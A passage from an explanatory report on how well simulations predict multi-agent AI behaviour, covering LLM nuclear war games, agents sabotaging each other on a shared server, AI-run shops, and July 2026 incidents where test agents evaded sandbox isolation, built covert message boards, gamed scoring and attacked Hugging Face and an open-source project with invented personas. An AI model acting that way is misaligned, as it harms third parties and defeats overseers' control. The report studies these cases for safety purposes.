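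The models' answers were also unstable, with the same answer given all five times to only 43% of the crisis prompts. The language a model reasons in may matter too. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

Fewer than 2% of answers and 95% of games look like contradictory results, but part of the difference is the unit of counting. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 32 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

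1 − 0.98³² ≈ 48%.

Deadlines, territorial rewards and an opponent's threats could explain much of the rest. Newer models alone probably don't explain it, since both studies included GPT-5.2.

### From a game to a real crisis

Very few real crises are available to check these rates against. Suppose historians agreed on 20 serious crises between nuclear powers, all of which ended without nuclear use. By the same calculation as for clean test runs, the underlying rate of nuclear use could still be as high as 14%. Such a record would reject 95% as a forecast for human leaders, but it could not distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 10%. It would also provide no evidence about crises in which language models advise or decide.

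Actions in a game also have no consequences outside it. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. A model may also treat the game as a test, although Rivera and colleagues told their agents that their actions would have real consequences.

Human players face some of the same limits, since they know the missiles are imaginary. League and Dawson argue that games give people a strong bias towards action, and that players' backgrounds and moods vary in ways designers can't fully control. Using many different players averages out some of that variation, but running one model a thousand times doesn't remove the model's bias.

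Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that war games are for studying human judgement, not for finding the best strategy. Much of their value is in showing how and why people make decisions under pressure, which is why organisers question the players afterwards. On this view, games between language models reveal something about the models but little about wars that humans would fight.

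A game can also expose a possibility that planners had dismissed. European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) gives the example of Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game with human players that ended in a nuclear exchange. The game helped move US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. Because the policy changed, nobody can find out how accurate the game's warning was. RAND, an American research organisation, has a similarly modest aim for its simulation of nuclear crises. *The RAND Ontological Model for Assessing Nuclear Crisis Escalation Risk (ROMANCER)*, by Geist, Goldfeld and colleagues, presents the simulation as a way to flag strategies that are riskier than they look, not to identify good ones.

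This defence is convincing for predictions about what could happen. When the players are language models, it is less convincing for the claim that games expose reasoning, because a model's written reasons may not be what produced its choice. A model may also repeat history instead of responding to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic war games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

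Researchers also disagree about why models escalate. Panda and Reddie suspect the training data, because the classic texts on nuclear strategy contain far more about threats and resolve than about backing down. Training data can't be the only reason computers escalate in war games. Lamparth and colleagues mention US military games from long before language models existed, in which computer models that replaced people used nuclear weapons more often than people did.

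League and Dawson propose a direct test that keeps the model and scenario fixed and varies only whether the players get a goal and whether they choose from a menu. They estimate it would take a few hundred runs. The test could show how much of the escalation comes from the game's design, but not how often real crises would escalate.

### Three agents and one server

Software agents can also escalate conflicts outside war games. In the same work as its pricing game, Anthropic gave three copies of a Claude model incompatible jobs: each had to rewrite the same piece of server software in a different programming language. Each copy worked from its own virtual machine, a simulated computer, while the software ran on a fourth machine that all three could change. None of them knew about the others at first. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 for each model it tested.

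With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other's accounts and disguised their own software to protect it. As in the war games, each side's defensive measures looked like attacks to the others, who responded more forcefully.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by outcome. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a solution, while the rest never settled. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of their episodes, whereas most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Agents that reached a truce often apologised in shared files, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

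The 98% figure is based only on how episodes ended. In some Mythos 5 episodes, one agent locked out the others and later reversed the lockout. Anthropic counted these as truces, though a company whose service was down during the lockout might classify them differently.

A truce also doesn't guarantee a good result for the users. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the three versions. In one, an agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The losers accepted the result and gave up the jobs their users had assigned.

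The truce rate could also differ if the agents came from several companies. Copies of one model may more easily recognise that they have conflicting instructions rather than hostile rivals, although similarity didn't help the agents in Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma.

Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had already seen in deployment, so the experiment shows that a testbed can reproduce this kind of conflict, but not that a testbed would have predicted it. Anthropic doesn't report how often the original behaviour occurred or how it ended, so outsiders can't compare rates in the testbed with those in deployment. The difference between models is closer to a forecast. If Mythos 5 agents also settle live conflicts peacefully more often than Opus 4.6 agents do, the testbed's ranking of the two will have been correct.

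### Checking the forecast on real servers

Developers could run that check, because a software conflict is much easier to copy and observe than a war. Locking an account has the same immediate effect on a test server as on a real one. Developers can use the same model and prompt in both places, restore the server from a backup and repeat the conflict. Logs can record who changed what and when. As more companies let several agents work on the same software, live conflicts should also become common enough to count.

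About 100 comparable live conflicts would usually be enough to distinguish a true truce rate of 98% from one of 90%. On average, 2 would end without a truce at the first rate and 10 at the second. For a fair comparison, a developer would have to record the predicted rate before release and classify live outcomes by the same rules as in the test. It would also need to record which models were involved, their instructions, what they were allowed to change and when a person intervened. Interventions affect the count because an engineer who stops a conflict after five minutes prevents any truce or lockout that might have followed.

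As with cartels, predicting the total number also requires knowing how often the conditions arise, which here means how often agents receive incompatible jobs. That figure has to come from a company's own records, which must include conflicts that the agents settled before anyone noticed. If the company counts only the cases that people complained about, forceful endings will look more common than they are.

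## Language-model agents in sandboxes and in live use

Companies have had language-model agents run real shops and bargain over people's belongings, and researchers have simulated similar jobs. None of the comparisons between simulation and live use is a strict paired trial, because the model, the tasks or the customers changed between the two. Comparisons in which less changed are better evidence of how well simulation predicts live behaviour.

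### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave an agent a simulated vending machine and $500, and charged it a daily fee of $2. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the takings. It could send emails, search the web and write notes. It needed the notes because it could see only the latest part of its history. A second agent did the physical work, such as filling the machine.

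The suppliers' emails came from another language model, GPT-4o, which used real product information from the web. The customers were a formula. GPT-4o gave each product a usual price, a usual level of sales and an elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Each day the simulator calculated, roughly,

sales = usual sales × (1 + elasticity × relative price difference) × adjustments for the day, weather and variety of stock,

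and added some random variation. Suppose a drink usually sells 10 cans a day at $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5. At $2.40, which is 20% higher, the formula gives 10 × (1 − 0.3), or 7 cans. These customers can buy less, but they can't ask for a discount.

Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales. A tester who saw only that run would have placed Sonnet below the averages of four models that it easily beat overall.

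The collapses usually began with a small mistake. On the morning of a supplier's expected delivery date, the agent assumed that the goods had arrived. When restocking failed, it looked for a much bigger problem. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku concluded that a supplier had cheated it and sent daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

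### The same job in a real office

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The setup was fairly close to the simulated task in Vending-Bench, since Andon Labs worked on both and the goal and most of the tools were similar. But the model was newer, and the customers were Anthropic employees who could message the agent and ask it to stock almost anything. The suppliers were still partly simulated, because Andon Labs staff received the agent's emails and played the wholesaler without telling it.

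The shop lost money. Its steepest loss came from metal cubes. The agent bought them after a customer's joke request made them popular, then priced them below what it had paid. It also turned down a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. Customers talked it into discounts and free goods. When one pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its employee discount, it announced an end to discount codes but brought them back within days.

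Later that year, Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) described seven real machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with six models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. These reports make it possible to compare failures in the simulation with failures in the shops:

| Failure | Vending-Bench | Real shops |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming that an order has arrived | The usual start of a collapse | Not among the reported failures |
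| Treating a misunderstanding as an emergency | Reported a $2 fee to the FBI | Sent many emails to Anthropic's security team |
| Inventing facts | Claimed to have surrendered its assets to the FBI | Invented a payment account, colleagues and a safety inspection |
| Giving in to customers' demands | Impossible, since customers could not write | Frequent and expensive |

The simulation therefore helped predict the agents' tendency to lose touch with their situation, but not their weakness with customers. In one of Andon Labs' shops, an agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay for it out of the new credit. More simulated runs could not have revealed this problem, because the formula could not generate such a request.

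Agents even used similar language in the simulated and real emergencies. In the simulation, Haiku threatened a supplier with "total nuclear legal intervention". In a real shop, an agent built on Claude 4 Sonnet responded to a delay in refunds with pages about a "nuclear" payment apocalypse. Andon Labs found that such language tended to escalate as agents talked to each other. It did not find power struggles, however, and over several months no shop agent tried to overrule the agent acting as its CEO.

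The simulated agents rarely recovered, but the real agent in Project Vend did. It invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee, claimed it would deliver goods in person wearing a blazer, and responded with alarm when staff corrected it, but it was working normally again by the end of the next day. People were there to question it, which may have helped, although Anthropic doesn't know why the episode ended.

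The failure rates in these offices are a poor guide to failure rates in ordinary shops. Customers tried to trick each of Andon Labs' deployments, often several times a day, which probably made failures more common. Staff also stepped in regularly and approved purchases, which made the failures less costly. For example, someone copied an employee's profile and persuaded an agent to offer MacBooks for $5 each, but a person had to approve the order and it never went through.

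### Better shops and harder simulations

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on a second phase, in which newer Claude models ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

Several things had changed at once, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. The employees who were the customers had also begun to tire of asking for deals. Wall Street Journal reporters put new pressure on the agents when Anthropic let them try the set-ups from both phases. According to Futurism, the newsroom's agents began with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

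Anthropic also added a CEO agent to impose discipline on the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses, so it gave less protection than one might expect from a second layer of oversight. On some nights the two agents wrote to each other for hours about "eternal transcendence", which a test of the shopkeeper alone could not have shown.

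Andon Labs then revised the simulation using what it had learned. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds among the additions. These should make the test more useful for new models, but agreement between Vending-Bench 2 and the earlier shops would not be a successful forecast, because the revision came after them.

Petersson's (2026) conference talk *Vending-Bench*, which shares its title with the original paper, describes harder real jobs. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran a café in Stockholm at a loss until Andon Labs replaced it with GPT-5.5, which seemed to do better. That is at least consistent with the simulated ranking at the time, which put GPT-5.5 third with no Gemini model above it. But Gemini had managed the café during the unusual weeks of publicity after it opened, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two models.

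When the team asked GPT-5.5 to justify the café's opening hours, it answered that there were no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at those times. A digital twin built from the same sales records would also have no evidence about evening demand, which a careless designer would miss.

Agents still lose track of their own decisions in live use. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent managing Andon Labs' San Francisco store forgot the policy it had written, then dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The store was losing money in September 2026, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

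### Replaying one real decision

The closest match between a live and a simulated setting comes from Andon Labs. A radio station run by Gemini had played a song associated with Nazi marches after a listener asked for it. Andon Labs copied the station's real history up to the request and simulated what followed 25 times for each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it.

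This method estimates how often a known incident would recur under nearly the same conditions. The results suggest that the original broadcast was not a one-off for Gemini models, although Petersson doesn't specify which version ran the station. Where a test recorded no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 11%. Because the method starts from a failure that someone has already noticed, it can show how often other models would repeat that failure, but not find new ones.

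### Bargaining with invented and real belongings

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulation in which some agents shop on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of businesses. They search, ask questions, negotiate and pay, but the customers, businesses and money are all synthetic. The researchers know every customer's needs, so they can calculate the best possible outcome and compare the agents' deals with it. The strongest models came close to that outcome when the search tool gave them ideal results. However, all the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave businesses 10 to 30 times as much advantage from replying quickly as from offering better quality.

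In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings for 69 employees. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and an agent then bargained for each of them with a budget of $100. The employees could not intervene during the bargaining. In the market whose deals were honoured, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

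The two projects are only loosely comparable. Microsoft simulated customers dealing with businesses, while Anthropic's participants were colleagues trading second-hand goods, who had little at stake and some reason to be pleasant. Anthropic doesn't report testing for the first-offer bias, but Project Deal could still provide a test, because a program chose at random which agent acted next, so chance partly decided whose offer came first.

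Anthropic ran four markets in which AI agents traded on people's behalf, but people carried out the deals from only one. Two of the markets used only Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12.

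Comparing raw average prices would have exaggerated this advantage. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55. That is more than twice the $2.45 that Anthropic found after accounting for which items were sold, so much of the raw difference probably came from the items. Even the adjusted figures may overstate bargaining skill if Opus was also better at choosing which deals to pursue.

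The participants hardly noticed the difference in results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A company that judged its agents by customer satisfaction might therefore miss a real financial disadvantage.

Instructing agents to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices after Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices. In Fish and colleagues' pricing simulation, however, a small change to the prompt clearly raised prices. Their agents could adjust to each other over 300 rounds, while most of Anthropic's agents haggled over single items, so neither result necessarily applies to the other setting.

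The four markets also produced similar numbers of deals. Of the 782 deals in total, 186 were in the real market, and the three markets that didn't count averaged 199 each. But the agents did the same thing in all four, and only the exchange of goods afterwards was different. The similar counts therefore show that the bargaining was repeatable, but they don't show that a simulation had predicted how people would trade.

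### A town where money stops moving

Larger simulations give agents homes, jobs and neighbours. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) put 100 agents on a real map of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and those that owned businesses could set prices and wages. The study accounts for every rupee in 91 runs.

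When Regmi and colleagues raised the arrival rate from one tourist every two hours to six an hour, business revenue became 4.62 times as high. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each earned about 3.07 times as much. Wages rose by only 3%, which could be due to chance, so wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. At both arrival rates, owners changed the prices of only about 0.3% of the 3,981 items on sale.

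Regmi and colleagues also gave 5,000 rupees directly to each of 20 randomly chosen agents. Almost 13 simulated days later, the agents still had 96.7% of the money. In other research, people usually spend 20% to 50% of an unexpected payment, so on this measure the agents clearly did not behave like human households.

The missing wage and price rises are harder to interpret. Agents used the price-setting tool about 18 times in roughly 28,000 actions per run, and the menus were partly designed to stay fixed. Nobody tested whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would have changed the result. The real map doesn't help, because the study doesn't compare the town's wages or prices with those in Pokhara. The first phase of Project Vend, which took place in a real shop, gives the result some support, because the agent raised a price in response to high demand only once. Agents may often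 leave prices alone unless their task makes them reconsider, as happens every round in the pricing games where agents collude.

Replacing the model, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome that the researchers compared. Median wealth fell by 22.9%, and 62.4% more agents moved between wealth groups. For each outcome, all nine matched pairs of runs moved in the same direction, which would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁹). Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, but six pairs may be too few to detect a modest effect.

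Results also depended on how long a run lasted. The rank correlation between agents' starting wealth and their later wealth averaged 0.964 after two weeks (nine runs) and 0.832 after 12 weeks (four runs), and was 0.752 in the single 26-week run. The correlation was lower in every 12-week run than in any two-week run, so the decline is probably real. A researcher who stopped after two weeks would have concluded that agents' wealth rankings barely change.

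### Five worlds, each run once

Emergence AI, a company that builds agents for businesses, produced much more dramatic results with far less repetition. In its *Emergence World*, agents lose energy over time, have to keep themselves alive, and can pass laws with 70% of the vote. Fortune (2026) reports on five worlds, each meant to last 15 days, four run by a single model and one by a mixture. Claude's world had no crime, while Grok's had 183 crimes and all its agents died within four days. Gemini 3 Flash's world had 683 crimes, according to heise online's *Research simulation*.

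Gemini's world had 683 crimes, nearly four times as many as Grok's, but both had roughly 46 per day. Grok's total was lower because its agents did not survive as long. Neither figure is strong evidence of how the models behave in general. One crime can set off others, so all 683 may have resulted from one early quarrel. Each world was run only once, so the results don't show how much the same model would vary between runs. In Vending-Bench, the same model can make a good profit in one run and no sales in another.

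The mixed world is the most interesting for multi-agent testing. Whale Alert's *Study finds continuous AI agents in Emergence World developed coordinated arson*, a secondary and rather weak source, reports that Claude agents were peaceful among themselves but used coercion when they lived with other models. If the result holds up in repeated runs, testing an agent only with copies of itself would not be enough to clear it for a mixed market. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the platform's makers consider it the best way to find out how AI can behave in the real world. They have no matching real community to check it against. Live news and weather feeds make the world look more realistic, but they are not evidence that its crime rate predicts anything outside it.

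### Agents on the open internet

Running agents on the open internet tests them in real conditions but allows little experimental control. In AI Village, which the non-profit Sage started in April 2025, agents with their own computers share a group chat and work towards goals that the organisers set. Their first goal was to raise money for charity, and they collected about $2,000. Human visitors could write in the chat, and they advised and sometimes distracted the agents, so the total doesn't measure what the agents could do alone.

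The project has also produced failures like those in the shops. Its organisers reported that over two weeks, several Claude agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, most of which contained errors or made-up claims. Andon Labs' agents had a similar tendency, but a human reviewer stopped at least one of their odder emails, a request to license algorithms from MIT. The same behaviour can therefore do more harm in one deployment than in another, depending on who checks the outgoing emails.

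Striking posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, are weak evidence of what agents do unprompted. The posts appeared to show emergent coordination on a huge scale, with agents founding religions and discussing how to talk without human readers. But owners could tell their agents what to write, and Wiz, a cloud-security company, found that humans could also post while posing as agents. Wiz also found that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of roughly 88 each. Counting striking posts doesn't help without knowing who was behind them.

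### Thirty agents with the same idea

Copies of one model can appear to coordinate because they tend to make the same choices. The 18 of 30 agents that picked the same name in Anthropic's experiment had all started building a game at the same moment and were naming a branch, a separate working copy of the code. The chance that two of the 30 agents, picked at random, both chose that name is (18/30) × (17/29), or about 35%. In a large group divided evenly among models from four developers, the chance would be about 9% if each model had a different most common choice and 60% of its copies picked it.

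Agents that adopt the same strategy can bring down a system, a more serious problem than a shared name, which is easy to fix. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Ten such programs would send that many requests in a little over two hours. Each agent's choice makes some sense on its own, so a test with one agent and an empty queue might not have revealed the problem.

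Agents also worked together less well in larger teams. When Anthropic increased a programming team from 10 to 80 agents, a smaller share of proposed changes made it into the final code, especially with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. A developer who tested only 10 agents would therefore have overestimated how well 80 would work together.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than these did, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation. The live token market, where 1,544 agents running one model bought the same token within an hour, supports this. A testbed should therefore copy the real mixture of models and histories. A testbed with only fresh copies of one model will probably exaggerate herding in a varied market, but it may be about right for a company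 that runs thousands of identical agents.

### Which failures carried over

Vending-Bench came out before Project Vend's shop had its worst weeks, so it counts as an informal forecast that agents would invent facts and turn small misunderstandings into emergencies. Both happened in the shops, with different models and real customers. These failures probably carried over because they start in the agent's reasoning and depend little on the outside world. The first simulation had no customers who asked for money, so it could not test whether agents would give it away.

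The evidence for shared blind spots is also fairly good, since they appeared in Anthropic's experiments, in its shop's CEO and in live trading. For the town's stagnant wages, the first-offer bias and the crime rates of simulated worlds, the argument for real-world relevance is still only that the simulations resemble real settings. The first-offer bias would be the easiest of these to check, because any marketplace that lets agents buy can record the order in which offers arrive and shuffle it for some customers.

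## Incident reports: coordination that no test was designed to find

Researchers built those shops, markets and towns to see how agents behave together. In July 2026, agents also coordinated in two security tests whose designers wanted to measure what each agent could do alone. In both tests, the agents acted against third parties.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software to decide what safeguards they needed. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and in each one an agent must turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. About 95% of the agents involved in the incident ran a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

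Each agent was supposed to work in its own sandbox, cut off from the open internet and the other agents, but agents began leaving each other messages on an internal service that OpenAI had provided for another purpose. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used this improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

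About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. From 11 to 13 July, they ran their own commands on its servers and copied private data and code. They divided up the work, and one of them handed out hundreds of assignments. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes they kept doing this in settings where they were meant to work alone.

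OpenAI had several warnings. Its technical report on the incident describes agents leaving each other messages during training in May. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a security test in which agents were doing the same, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. The agents caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI then cleared the agents' message board, fixed the weakness they had exploited, and restarted its security tests on 7 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the agents rebuilt the board by a completely different method two days after the fix.

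The restart, like Waymo's approval of its construction-zone update, was a false clearance by a company's whole safety process. OpenAI had closed one route without changing the agents' tendency to look for others. Its later review of one training run for the research model found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly flat while the more serious kind rose sharply, a change that a count of all unauthorised messages would have missed.

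Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's internal systems started a separate investigation. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found that their agents had held some of the credentials that Hugging Face had replaced after the break-in. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

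### Why the agents did it

OpenAI and METR give different accounts of the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents trying to steal the answers to their tasks. METR concludes that most were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring program. It examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and judged that about 60% had this as their main motive and about 30% were mainly looking for answers or other agents' attempts.

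The agents thought the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any shortcut, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. Greenblatt (2026) points out in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had found a universal way to cheat within four hours and could simply have used it. On METR's account, much of their later activity therefore came from a false belief about the test. A perfect simulation of the real scoring rules would not have predicted that activity unless the simulated agents had formed the same belief.

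METR's evidence has weaknesses. Its three investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days on OpenAI's premises, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that the agents had faked, although the fakes METR found were small experiments.

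OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. The tasks clearly mattered, since the 198 of 898 that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. But impossible tasks also occur outside security tests. In May, an agent had tried to break into the same internal service because it could not open the files linked from a spreadsheet, a problem that could arise in any office. METR's agreed remit did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

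### The AI Security Institute's test

A few days after OpenAI's announcement, agents from two developers acted against outsiders during a British government test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated computer networks, one new and one older, that were built to measure how well agents can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet.

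AISI had isolated the agents from its internal systems, and no agent tried to break out. It had deliberately given them internet access, partly so they could download tools. In the most serious case, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer. The agent then used a second account to try to discredit the student, but the maintainer refused the code.

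The coordination was much looser than at OpenAI. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI's security team discovered the activity on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and nobody had been watching the agents' actions in real time.

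AISI says the evidence so far is mixed on whether the agents knew that their targets were real. The cause of the agents' behaviour is also uncertain. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but other agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed. AISI says it did not expect behaviour this severe, but the programmer Willison (2026) finds it entirely unsurprising that agents with open internet access and disabled safety filters attacked real targets.

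Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before OpenAI had connected it to the test, and a member of the public spotted the malicious code in AISI's case. This outside evidence is hard to reconcile with some commentators' suspicion, reported by Out-Law, that the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' models.

The results are also weak evidence for ranking the models. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But later agents used what an earlier one had left behind. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one agent's sustained effort, so the nine runs may be closer to one event than to nine independent ones.

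### From safe agents to unsafe groups

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argued in August 2026 that a group of agents often lacks safety properties that every member has, and can also have dangerous abilities that no member has. Anderson's clearest example is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking pieces, which they gave to other Claude agents. Each agent could have passed a test of whether it refuses openly harmful requests.

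The number of agents matters too. In an invented example, an agent sets up an unauthorised message board in one run out of a thousand. A developer who tests 100 agents separately has about a 90% chance of never seeing this happen (0.999^100). If 10,000 such agents share a system, the chance that at least one of them starts a board is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%.

The outcome then depends on how many other agents join, and a developer cannot learn that by testing one agent alone. At OpenAI, METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period joined the attack. One of them reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one.

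The 90% may overstate the group's influence. As Anderson points out, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so these agents may have been unusually willing to join. A developer could test this in a sealed copy of the system by giving a random half of the agents a board with an attack already under way. If the agents without the board attacked just as often, the board would not be the cause.

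METR believes that the agents, working as a group, reached several milestones that even a long-running single agent probably could not have reached, but says it is hard to tell how much of their coordination helped and how much was a distraction. In experiments by Anthropic that Anderson cites, coordinated agents found about as many software weaknesses as separate agents did when both processed the same amount of text. Anderson expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where attackers can try many things before anyone responds.

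Developers publish few tests of this kind. Anderson says the only multi-agent tests in system cards published by late August 2026 are Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests of group abilities in the card for Claude Opus 5. This excludes research that developers publish separately, such as Anthropic's experiment with three agents on one server.

Anderson notes that *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a paper by outside researchers, had warned that groups of agents could develop dangerous abilities or goals that no single member has. The warning was correct about what could happen, and it gave developers a reason to look for coordination. Forecasting what happened in July would have required much more detail, including which agents would coordinate, under what conditions and how many would join.

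The OpenAI incident also happened where testing for coordination should be easiest. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts groups of agents by how much common control there is over them. OpenAI's agents belong in the simplest category, in which one organisation controls every agent and can stop them all. A company whose agents deal with other companies' agents controls only its own and cannot stop the rest.

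### When a test becomes the incident

Testers at both organisations found the coordination before anyone had reported anything similar from public use. This is some evidence that watching many agents before release can reveal dangerous group behaviour. But the agents were already acting on real systems when the testers noticed, so it is not evidence that a simulation predicted the coordination. At OpenAI the boundary between the test and the outside world had failed, and at AISI it was open by design. For either test to count as a forecast, the same coordination would have had to appear in a sealed test first.

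Coordination can also distort a test's results. If an agent solves a task with help from the board, its score reflects the group's ability and overstates its own. Testers therefore need to check that runs are isolated from each other, even when they only want to measure one agent's ability.

### Six runs in 141,006

These incidents are public because something went wrong and somebody noticed. Calculating how often such incidents happen would also require a count of the groups of agents that had a similar opportunity and did nothing unusual, and nobody has published one.

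The closest figure comes from Anthropic, which searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement and found three incidents involving six of 141,006 security-test runs, or about one run in 23,500 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The rate in AISI's test was one in 12, nearly 2,000 times as high. Neither figure is a rate of coordination, and the two measure different things. Anthropic counted unauthorised access to real systems across a large number of tests, while AISI counted a wider range of actions in a single evaluation in which every agent had internet access.

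Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. The burst of disclosures in July and August may therefore be partly due to people looking harder.

The agents in these tests also had fewer safeguards than those in public use. AISI switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and OpenAI's agents ran without its usual filters, instructions and automatic review of risky actions. In its own incidents, Anthropic removed the filters and monitoring but kept the models' safety training. After the attack, OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its normal product software and instructions could reduce the agents' tendency to break into other systems by more than 99%.

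Reducing each agent's risk a hundredfold doesn't necessarily make a group a hundred times safer. In the invented example, the chance that a given agent starts a message board would fall from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. Among 10,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so would fall from near certainty to about 10%. Among a million agents, it would still be nearly certain that at least one does, even at the lower rate.

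## Agents that recognise a test

Language models often recognise or suspect that they are in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This can make a forecast wrong even when the simulated system is accurate, because an agent may act differently if it thinks someone is grading it or nothing real is at stake. AISI found mixed evidence on whether the agents in its July test knew their targets were real.

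### What makes a test recognisable

Suppose a developer tests an office agent on an invented firm called Example Corp, whose inbox holds eleven routine emails and one that reveals a fraud, with all the evidence attached. The agent could suspect a test because a real inbox holds thousands of emails, most of them irrelevant, and evidence of fraud is rarely so complete. It also has good reason to doubt that the firm exists if it makes a payment and no balance changes, or if it writes to colleagues who never reply.

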